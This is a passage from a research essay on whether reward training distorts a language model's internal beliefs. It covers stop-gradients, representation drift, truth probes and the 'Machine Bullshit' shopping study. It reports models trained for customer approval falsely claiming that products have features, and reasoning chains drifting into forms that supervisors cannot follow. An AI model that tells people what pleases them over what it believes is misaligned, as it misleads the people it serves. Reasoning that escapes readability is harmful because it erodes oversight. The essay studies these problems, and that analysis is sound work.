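Developers can restore the pull by mixing pretraining data into RLHF, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models in 2022. If the prediction loss has weight λ, the belief in the example settles at 1 + 0.3/λ, which is 2.0 days for λ = 0.3 and 1.1 days for λ = 3. Increasing λ reduces the error but never eliminates it.

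The KL penalty works similarly but pulls the estimate towards the reference model's. Suppose the model's forecast is a bell curve centred on w with a standard deviation of one day. The KL divergence from a reference model centred on w₀ is then (w − w₀)²/2, and with a penalty of strength β the estimate settles at w₀ + 0.3/β. If a software update cuts the battery life to 0.8 days, fresh data pull the estimate towards 0.8, but the penalty still pulls it towards the reference model's 1.0.

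*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, when the reward model is imperfect, the trained model falls further short of the ideal as the reward model's error grows and as the KL penalty shrinks. The penalty therefore shields the model only partially, and the degree of shielding depends on how much reward the developer is willing to give up.

### From a frozen trunk to no wall

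Freezing the trunk is the strictest way to shield it from reward. Developers train it on prediction, fix its weights, and then let reward train only the heads. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn from images. They trained the trunk to recognise which pairs of images came from nearly the same moment, a task that involves no reward. In one set of experiments, they pretrained trunks on expert demonstrations and then froze them. In another, the trunk kept learning from its own task while the policy learned from reward, and these agents matched or outperformed ordinary end-to-end reinforcement learning in most environments.

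The Dreamer agents apply the idea to a full world model. They learn to predict what will happen, then practise inside those predictions to train an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In the versions before Dreamer 4, the actor's and critic's losses do not update the world model. It keeps learning from recorded experience, including how to predict rewards.

Dreamer 4 freezes more, but only at the end. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, in three phases:

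1. A transformer learns to predict the video, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions where they are available.
2. The developers add task tokens to the same transformer and train it to predict the players' actions and rewards as well. Video prediction continues.
3. The policy practises on imagined video. Only the policy and value heads change, and the transformer stays frozen.

In the second phase, the losses for predicting actions and rewards do shape the transformer. They train it to recognize which situations earn reward, but not to predict more reward than the recordings contain. In the forward pass, Hafner and colleagues also prevent the video representations from attending to the task tokens, though the task tokens can attend to the video representations. An instruction to find diamonds can therefore affect the model's forecast only through the agent's actions.

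The resulting agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games. It was the first agent to do so by learning only from recordings, and the task takes more than 20,000 actions. Freezing the transformer in the third phase kept reinforcement learning from changing it and sacrificed little performance. Unfreezing it would have required more computation, and the prediction losses would have had to keep running so that the transformer didn't lose its abilities.

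Phasic Policy Gradient separates the two kinds of training in time. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes a version in which the actor and critic share a trunk. During the policy phase, the actor trains the trunk and a stop-gradient keeps out the critic's loss. In an occasional auxiliary phase, the critic's predictions train the trunk, while a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes. Reward therefore shapes the trunk throughout the policy phase, because the stop-gradient blocks the critic, which is a predictor, and not the actor.

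A stop-gradient in a network's code is therefore not enough to show that its beliefs are protected from reward. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a robot to navigate dark industrial sites, also gives its critic a detached copy of the trunk's activations while the actor keeps training the trunk. This avoids the need for a second trunk and protects the policy from the critic's errors, but reward still shapes the trunk through the actor.

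MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without being given their rules, doesn't shield its model from reward. The model predicts the reward, the value of a position and the policy's choice of move, and these predictions train the whole network. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so it can discard whatever planning doesn't use. A shop assistant built this way would learn how each reply affects the customer's mood. If "yes" pleases customers whether or not the phone has 5G, the model doesn't need to represent that fact, and the assistant would have no belief about 5G.

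### Robot models that lose their language

Most of the direct evidence for blocking gradients comes from robotics. Developers often take a model pretrained on web images and text and attach an action expert, a smaller network that produces continuous movements. The expert starts with random weights, so its first gradients carry little useful information, yet they flow into the pretrained model.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied the damage done when an action expert's gradients reach the pretrained network, in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their company's earlier model, π0, let these gradients through. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the robot ignored the instruction and grabbed a piece of rubbish. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks the expert's gradients while the pretrained network learns from general image-and-text data and from the same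 movements written as discrete tokens. Because the expert reads the network through attention, the stop-gradient has to cover both the keys and the values.

On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly. On the DROID benchmark of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09, so that difference is weak evidence by itself. A model with its pretrained network frozen did much worse, scoring 0% at folding shirts, because the network's earlier training hadn't taught it what a robot needs to know. Driess and colleagues consider blocking the gradient sensible only if the network also learns to predict actions in some other way.

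A model trained without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well when the training mix included general image-and-text data. Those data protect the model in the same way as the pull towards the truth does in the one-weight example.

Later work supports the main finding. *Wiring Matters* (2026) added an extra head to a robot model. The model averaged 96.2% when the head's gradient was blocked from the trunk and 85.5% when it wasn't. The unblocked version scored 7.6 points lower than the same model with no extra head. It still handled objects as well, but was worse at identifying which object the instruction meant. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists knowledge insulation among the refinements that apply across the main designs.

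These experiments block gradients from imitation or auxiliary tasks, not from reward. They show that a new module can damage what a pretrained network knows, so reward could plausibly do similar damage. But a reward for pleasing customers would push beliefs consistently towards what customers want to hear, whereas random early gradients have no preferred direction.

*Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (2026) comes closer to the concern about approval. It proposes that no loss computed from labels, instructions or social feedback should change the part of a world model that sorts observations into symbols. When language gradients reached that part, the variety of symbols fell in all three training runs, by an average of 7.9 percentage points with a spread of 6.2. Three runs are too few to establish the size of the drop.

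### A reward that removed "not found"

In one experiment, reward damaged a yes-or-no judgement and blocking a gradient preserved it. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to find objects in images. Given a request such as "red car", the model first outputs whether the object is present, then marks each instance. The reward penalises missed and spurious objects.

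The researchers used only images that contained the requested object, so "found" was always the right answer, and the updates reinforced it until the model said it almost regardless of whether the object was there. The correlation between the model's answers and the truth, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, fell from 59.6 before reinforcement learning to 38.8 afterwards. When the researchers excluded the "found" and "not found" tokens from the reward gradient, it was 62.2.

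On images that contained the object, the usual measure of detection quality rose from 62.2 to 66.0 in the damaged model but only to 63.9 in the protected one. A developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen the damaged model, even though it no longer detected whether the object was present.

The block applied only at the two tokens, so reward from the rest of the answer continued to train the shared network, but the judgement survived. In this case, keeping reward away from the statement was enough. The shop can't copy this remedy directly, because "yes" is the action its reward is supposed to train. It would need a separate prediction of whether the phone has 5G, made before the reply and excluded from the reward.

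### Tests in language models

In *Rethinking Local Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) put a stop-gradient halfway up language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, so the task trained only the upper half. The lower half learned to reconstruct the model's input from its own activations, which was meant to preserve general features. The researchers compared this with ordinary training in reinforcement learning on school mathematics and in supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

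The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions.

| Model and training | Before | Ordinary training | Gradient blocked halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 64.75 | 64.52 | 64.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 54.56 | 54.53 | 54.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions | 64.75 | 52.28 | 54.86 |
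| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions | 54.56 | 47.39 | 52.67 |

Fine-tuning on instructions did far more damage than reinforcement learning, and the gradient block prevented part of that damage. The differences under reinforcement learning are too small to interpret. In a separate check, Shi and colleagues randomly changed the Qwen model's lower layers by about two parts in ten million, and its TruthfulQA score moved by 0.73 points. A reward for correct sums also creates little incentive to change a model's answers about anything else.

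The upper half, which the reward trains, still helps determine what the model predicts, so the protected lower half is not a world model in the sense that matters here. When the researchers gave the lower half a next-token prediction task instead of reconstruction, performance dropped severely. Splitting a language model in the middle therefore doesn't separate its predictor from its policy.

In another experiment, letting a prediction loss train the policy made its performance collapse. In *GrowMTP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up reinforcement learning with a draft head, which guesses several of the policy's next tokens at once. The policy then checks the guesses and accepts or rejects them. When the head's prediction loss also trained the policy, the number of tokens produced per check on mathematics rose to 3.99, from 2.65 with a frozen head, but the policy's score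 on held-out problems fell to zero. When the head was detached, so that the same loss trained only the head, the number was 3.18 and the score did not collapse.

A likely explanation is that the main model became easier to predict. A draft head scores well if it learns to predict good answers, but also if the main model changes to give more predictable ones. This is the same incentive as in performative prediction, except that the influence passes through shared weights instead of readers. It is also a reason to block gradients in both directions, since training the predictor may distort the policy, just as reward may distort the predictor.

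Some designs separate the losses but not the weights. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that when a program checks the answers, the gradient for getting answers right conflicts with the gradient for stating accurate confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, read a model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and train it with its own loss, while reward trains the text. The two losses score different tokens but change the same network, so reward for the text can still shift the confidence estimate.

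None of these experiments rewards a language model for pleasing people and then checks whether a shielded predictor's estimates stay the same. Liang and colleagues' shopping setup would suit such a test because it already measures the model's probability separately from its reply.

### Predicting what the task doesn't need

Shielding a world model from reward has a drawback that researchers call objective mismatch. A model trained only to predict will use its limited capacity for whatever lowers the prediction loss most, which may not be what the policy needs.

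Suppose a product page has 2,000 tokens, and only one of them reveals whether the phone has 5G. Raising the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by about 0.0003. Making every other token just 0.1% more probable lowers it by about 0.001. A network with capacity for only one of these improvements will learn to predict the sales copy better, even though customers care about 5G.

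Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the mismatch is complete. An agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. Choosing an action requires knowing only whether the current part is good, while predicting future reward requires knowing how many parts are left. A policy given only the ideal representation for predicting reward couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, so its best option would be to reject everything.

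They found a similar division in networks trained on 16 video games. They gave the actor and critic separate trunks and measured how well each trunk's activations distinguished consecutive moments from unrelated ones. The critic's activations contained about four times as much of this information as a shared trunk's, and the actor's contained 96% less. Apparently, rewarding a network for acting well does little to make it model how events unfold.

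In the same experiments, agents with separate trunks outperformed agents with a shared trunk that had four times as many weights, which suggests that the benefits of separation can outweigh its drawbacks. The critic, which predicts reward, is a proxy for a world model here, so the result doesn't settle how well a general predictor would do. Dreamer 4 provides some evidence on that question. A policy that learned to imitate players did better when it started from the video-prediction model than when it started from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text.

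Developers can reduce the mismatch without letting reward influence beliefs. Dreamer 4 learns to predict players' actions and rewards, and knowledge insulation trains the pretrained network to predict the robot's movements. Both methods add prediction targets so that the world model learns what matters for the task. The shop could likewise give extra weight to predicting the 5G entry, using an accuracy score that gives no credit for optimism.

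### Ways around the wall

Gradients can get past a badly placed stop-gradient. Some language models use the same weights to embed input tokens and to select output tokens. Shi and colleagues had to treat these as two separate sets of weights, because otherwise the task's gradient at the output would have changed the input layer below the stop-gradient.

Reward can also affect a world model through its data. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, an actor with its own trunk carried 37% more information about future reward than a shared trunk did, although no gradient from the critic could reach the actor. The critic's estimates help determine which actions training reinforces, so they influence where the agent goes and what it sees. More of this information was present in the situations the agent encountered, and the actor hadn't become significantly better at extracting it.

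Selecting training data for success can make a predictor optimistic, even if no agent collected the data. Half of the data for Dreamer 4's task training came from recordings in which players had accomplished one of the tasks. To avoid optimistic predictions, Hafner and colleagues trained video prediction only on the other half, which they had sampled evenly. Suppose an action works 10% of the time in the evenly sampled recordings and every time in the successful ones. A predictor trained on an equal mix would predict a 55% chance of success.

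The shop faces the same problem if it retrains its world model on the assistant's conversations. Each false "yes" enters the data as text about a phone, and a predictor that treats that text as evidence will raise its estimate even though the stop-gradient is working. Scientist AI's contextualization would record each reply as something the assistant said, but this prevents the problem only if the predictor also learns how unreliable the assistant is.

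Developers can also bring reward back when they choose between models, as in the selection tests by Krueger and colleagues. If the shop trains two world models on accuracy alone and keeps whichever leads to happier customers, it will probably keep the more optimistic one.

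## How far do weights and representations move during reinforcement learning?

Without a stop-gradient, training on reward can change every weight in a language model. The size of the change depends on what researchers measure. Some compare the weights before and after training, some compare the outputs, and others measure representation drift, the change in a model's representations between two points in its training.

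| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights changed | The numbers stored in the network | What the changed weights do |
| KL divergence of outputs | Token probabilities on chosen prompts | Internal changes that don't affect those prompts, and large changes at a few tokens |
| Movement of concept directions | Average activations for contrasting texts, such as refusals and compliant replies | Concepts that nobody chose to test |
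| Features in a sparse autoencoder | How strongly each of thousands of learned patterns is active | Activity that the autoencoder can't reconstruct |

### Most stored weights stay the same

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that changed during reinforcement learning were spread across nearly every layer. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models had almost exactly the same weights as the originals and performed at least as well.

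Rounding is much of the reason that most weights appear unchanged in these results. Developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the software rounds the weight to this format. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

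Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates accumulate. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked both copies in a model with 30 billion weights. Each step changed more than 99% of the 32-bit weights but less than 1% of the bfloat16 weights. In an 8-bit format, only 0.07% of the weights changed, although the underlying training was the same.

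Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 70% of the weights in one model were never updated during training. But Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their own training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The resulting models performed identically to the earlier ones, but no weights stayed unchanged.

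Rounding is only part of the explanation, because small updates can add up over a whole run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the changes in public models again, using a tolerance scaled to the size of each weight. Mukherjee and colleagues had used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. With the scaled tolerance, RLVR still left more weights unchanged than SFT (36% to 92%, compared with 0.6% to 18.8%), but the share of unchanged weights was often much lower than first reported. In one small model, only 38% of the weights stayed the same after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 46% to 54% in three other runs from the same starting point.

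Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained network influences which weights reinforcement learning changes. Five runs that started from the same model but used different data changed many of the same weights. Of the weights that at least one of two runs changed, both runs changed about 58% on average, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When the researchers rearranged the weights in two layers of another model without altering what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. Reinforcement learning also tended to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a layer's main computations, which SFT changes heavily.

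### Output change and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that shows whether a model has lost anything it knew, which a count of changed weights does not. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some copies were trained with SFT and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

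As the models improved on the new task through reinforcement learning, their scores on older tasks barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, they improved on the new task but got worse at the old ones. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy task with images of digits. In the toy task, the size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation, and the size of the activation changes for 52% to 55%. Large changes in weights or activations are therefore a poor sign, by themselves, that a network has forgotten something.

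The toy task also suggests why reinforcement learning moves outputs less. The network had to label images of digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network initially gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to "9". Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the even ones, which moves the probabilities towards 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". SFT on examples that label every even digit "2" would push the network towards an answer it almost never gave.

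Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this for rewards of 0 or 1. Under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully rewarded policy that is closest to the starting one in KL divergence. If the starting model gives a rewarded answer with probability p, and the policy can take any form, that distance is

−ln p.

The smallest KL divergence from the starting model to a policy that always succeeds is 0.22 nats when the starting model already succeeds 80% of the time and 3.9 nats when it succeeds 2% of the time. The closest policy can still be a bad one. If only "yes" is rewarded and the starting model says it 10% of the time, the closest fully rewarded policy says "yes" every time, even when that is wrong.

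Learning from the model's own outputs was the decisive factor. A simple method that reinforced correct samples and ignored incorrect ones preserved old abilities about as well as the standard algorithm. SFT could do even better when the researchers chose labels for the digits that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point. They had no explanation of how larger output changes cause forgetting and had not tested the relationship at frontier scale.

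### How small changes can have large effects

Average KL divergence per token can be small because most of a reply hasn't changed. Suppose training changes the probabilities at only one token of a 200-token sales reply, raising "yes" from 10% to 94%. The KL divergence at that token is 1.94, but the average over the reply is about 0.01. Shifting an even choice between two tokens from 50% to 57% at every position would give about the same average, and the customer might not notice the change.

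*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of concentration in real models. It compared pretrained models with versions that had learned mathematics from correctness rewards. Given the same preceding text, the two versions differed most at the first two tokens of a reply and largely agreed after that. In Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning raised the probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65.

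Giving the pretrained model that opening, without changing any weights, raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. The words matter because of what followed them in the training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a late part of that data and retrained the model, it scored 37% with an opening that used "Chicken", compared with 2% without the replacement. An opening that began with an apology also made the pretrained Olmo model refuse harmless as well as harmful requests, while one that began with "Okay" and a comma led to more harmful replies.

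Small weight changes can matter as much as large ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, undid a random half of the weight changes from reinforcement learning and, separately, from SFT. The average score on six reasoning tests fell by 5.6 points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 points for SFT, even though the SFT changes were much larger. The changes from reinforcement learning were less redundant, so undoing half of them did more damage.

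### Concept directions

Researchers can also test whether a network still distinguishes particular concepts. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They took four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained copies on mathematics or programming using either SFT or RLVR. They also measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, hallucination, sycophancy and refusal.

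The average shift, in either direction, was 1.53 percentage points after RLVR and 4.96 after SFT. With a margin of five points, 47 of 60 combinations of model and measure were statistically equivalent to the starting point after RLVR, 10 were unclear and three had shifted. After SFT, 18 had shifted, and improvements were about as common as declines. Adding a KL penalty to SFT roughly halved the drift at the strongest setting but reduced some of the improvements.

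Under RLVR, Llama3.1-8B resisted more attempts to bypass its safeguards and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but its hallucination rate rose sharply. The hallucination test includes questions about things that don't exist, and after training the model answered more often instead of declining. Training could have changed its policy without changing its beliefs. A shop assistant with the same tendency would guess whether a phone has 5G when the entry is blank, even if it still estimated the probability at 0.3.

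To look inside the models, Elcock and colleagues used pairs of similar texts that differed in one respect, such as whether the speaker sought power. They averaged the activations for each side at the last token of the input. The difference between the two averages is the concept's direction, and its length shows how far apart the model keeps the two kinds of text. They then calculated

length after training / length before training.

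A ratio of 0.87 means the two averages have moved 13% closer together. SFT brought several pairs closer, especially for refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left most ratios near 1. Across the trained models, changes in length correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute values from 0.57 to 0.95. During SFT, some behaviour partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from the starting point, so a return to old behaviour doesn't prove that the old representations have returned.

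The ratio can miss some kinds of drift, because it would stay at 1 if a direction turned without changing length. The seven concepts that Elcock and colleagues tracked also didn't include truth, which researchers usually study with probes.

### Features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for changes without choosing the concepts in advance. It is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a long list. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used one with 12,288 features:

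activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₂₂₈₈d₁₂₂₈₈.

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The autoencoder keeps the 32 largest values of z and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the sum match the original activations as closely as possible. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the text where it is most active.

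Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other. Du and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called Fixed-SAE Track, which trains a single autoencoder on activations from every stage of a training run and uses it to encode them all. A feature's drift is its average activity at the end of the run minus its average at the start.

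They applied this to a model with 1.5 billion weights being trained on mathematics with RLVR, using 13 checkpoints from step 0 to step 600. About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest drift was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps.

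To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers added the strengthened directions to the original model's activations, a technique called steering.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 600 steps of RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

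According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but in these results the steered model scored slightly higher than the trained one. The margins of error are wide enough that the two may be equally good. Both improved mainly by putting answers where the grading program could find them. Stronger steering eventually broke the model, and its score fell to zero.

Training had a larger effect when Du and colleagues continued it for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking. With longer training, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model improved at mathematics and not only at presenting its answers. The researchers also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features from a trained model cut accuracy on school problems from 35.8%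 to 24.2%, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The trained model kept the features active throughout a solution, which a fixed change to the activations could not reproduce.

The autoencoder did not account for about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed a change in the model's beliefs. The main drift measurements also came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. Larger models showed a similar strengthening of formatting features, but tests of whether the features caused the behaviour were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion weights.

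### Strange reasoning and new abilities

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually ignores those steps when assigning reward, so a model that writes nonsense and then the right answer earns as much as one that reasons in plain English. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) show that this leaves the wording of the steps free to move away from ordinary human language, which they call "language drift".

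RLVR provably sets no upper limit on language drift, measured as KL divergence from human language, whereas SFT does, because its loss rises when the model departs from the example texts. These results describe what the training objectives allow, so a particular SFT run could still drift further than a particular RLVR run.

According to another of their theorems, limiting language drift also limits the highest reachable reward. This doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy, because the theorem counts the final answer as part of the language. A model that explained everything in perfect English and became ever more certain of the right answer would still drift without limit, since people sometimes give wrong answers.

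Sullivan and Koller trained three pretrained models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on school mathematics. They showed three other language models parts of each model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess that model's answer. The reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

Before training, Qwen answered about 61% of the problems correctly, but it often added irrelevant text after the answer. Most of its gain came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had solved fewer than one in ten, so they had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a task requires new behaviour. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues, since the nearest successful policy is further away when the starting model rarely succeeds. But the three small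 models differ in many other ways, and results from one dataset can't rule out those differences as the cause.

Separate Llama or Gemma runs also diverged from each other. Models with the same starting weights and training problems were worse at following each other's reasoning after RLVR than after SFT. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model will interpret another's reasoning well just because the two are closely related.

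Researchers dispute whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a mathematics model had failed before training and solved afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before training, it solved all 29 at least once. But Sullivan and Koller cite Liu and colleagues' finding that models can develop new behaviour when trained on unfamiliar reasoning tasks with ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that only 38% of the ProRL model's weights were unchanged. Short runs on familiar problems may therefore understate how much reinforcement learning can change a model.

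### Human feedback and larger models

The evidence in this section doesn't establish how far RLHF itself moves a network. The findings on outputs and representations come from RLVR or similar training with a reward for success. In studies of weights, some of the models described as examples of RLHF were trained differently. The two that Zhu and colleagues examined used DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model scoring new replies during training. Mukherjee and colleagues included several such methods in their count, alongside reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning. Miahi and Belilovsky cite one of those results as evidence about RLHF, but it comes from a mathematics model.

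RLHF could move a model further than RLVR because its rewards are finer. RLVR rewards are often only 0 or 1, and common algorithms compare several replies to the same prompt. When all of them are correct, the comparison provides no training signal. A learned reward model nearly always scores one reply above another, so training can keep changing the model. Sullivan and Koller cite an extreme case from 2022, in which a model rewarded by a sentiment classifier learned to repeat a single token.

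A reward for correct mathematics also differs from customer approval in that it doesn't favour optimistic claims about phones. A small average drift after mathematics training is therefore weak evidence that the shop assistant's estimates would remain intact after training on customer satisfaction.

Evidence from the largest models is mostly about weights. Hu and colleagues tested models with up to 671 billion weights, and in the largest, each step soon left more than 99.5% of the bfloat16 values unchanged. This confirms that individual steps are small, but doesn't show how far the weights move over thousands of steps. Elcock and colleagues and Du and colleagues measured representations, but only in models with at most 8 billion weights. Much of the early score gain in Du and colleagues' model also came from learning to format its answers. Frontier models already do that reliably, so further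 training has to improve their scores in other ways, which may require larger changes inside the network.

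## After training on reward, does a model still represent what is true?

A model can lose particular facts even when the average drift is small, so researchers have also checked whether models still represent specific facts. Most of their results suggest that later training changes what models say more than what they represent, but each method of reading a belief can measure something else instead.

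### Tracing where a network keeps a fact

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Fixed-SAE Track, compares pretrained models with the same models after the later stages of training. It mainly uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes.

1. The network reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers save its activations.
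2. The network reads a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. The network reads the false statement again, but this time the researchers replace the activations at one token in one layer with the saved ones from the true statement.

Each prompt begins with four labelled examples, so the network responds with "TRUE" or "FALSE". After each replacement, the researchers calculate

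ln(probability of "TRUE" / probability of "FALSE").

If a replacement raises this number a lot, the activations at that location carry information that the network uses to judge the statement. Repeating the test for every token and layer shows which locations carry such information.

The maps for the pretrained and final versions of Llama-3.1-8B were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. In both versions, the important locations were the subject, the object and the last token. The result also held for facts taken from the fine-tuning data. The measure is fairly coarse, because Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. In two of the seven sets, at least one location differed by half the full scale.

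Two networks can store a fact in the same place but encode it differently. Patching activations from one model into the other tests for this. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the later model, but patching in the opposite direction often failed to restore the answer "TRUE". The later model could therefore still use the old representations, but training had also added new ones that the pretrained model couldn't use.

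### Directions for truth and refusal

The researchers also looked for a truthfulness direction, which they calculated from true and false statements using the same method Elcock and colleagues used for concept directions. A probe can then classify a new statement by how far the model's activations for it point in that direction.

The direction barely changed during later training. A probe that Du and colleagues fitted on the pretrained Llama model classified between 81% and 99% of statements correctly when applied to the final model, depending on the subject. Probes fitted on the final model scored between 82% and 99%. Adding or subtracting the pretrained model's direction also flipped the final model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as using the final model's own direction.

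Refusal was different, because the pretrained model's refusal direction had little effect on the final Llama model. The final model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut that to 1%, while removing the pretrained model's direction cut it only to 95%. On harmless requests, the final model refused every time when its own direction was added, but only 8% of the time when the pretrained model's direction was added.

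This fits the distinction between belief and policy, since refusal is an action, and developers train it mostly after pretraining. The pretrained model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it may never have had a well-formed refusal direction for post-training to preserve.

The study is weaker evidence about reward. Its final models had been through every stage of training after pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reward from that of supervised fine-tuning. Versions with supervised fine-tuning alone gave similar results for knowledge and truthfulness. The statements were also uncontroversial facts about things like cities, translations and chemical symbols. Nobody had rewarded the models for getting these facts wrong, whereas training a model to please customers might reward it for saying false things.

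### A reward that favoured false claims

*Machine Bullshit* covers that case with 1,200 shopping scenarios, each with three products. Liang and colleagues focused on the cheapest product, because customers are happiest when that one has the feature they want. They made three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's private table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or had no entry for it.

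The table below shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Missing | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

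After training, Llama-3-8b told most customers that the product had the feature even when its table showed otherwise. These claims alone can't show whether the model had stopped registering the table's contents or had stopped reporting them, so the researchers also needed to measure its beliefs.

### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang and colleagues turned this into a number, the Bullshit Index, by comparing a model's claims with its beliefs:

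index = 1 − |r|

r = (average belief when it claims "yes" − average belief when it claims "no") / s × √(q(1 − q)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of claims that are "yes", and r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs closely, and near 1 if they are unrelated to the beliefs.

Suppose the assistant gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of having 5G, which have a standard deviation of about 0.32. Those beliefs stay fixed, and only the assistant's claims about the phones change.

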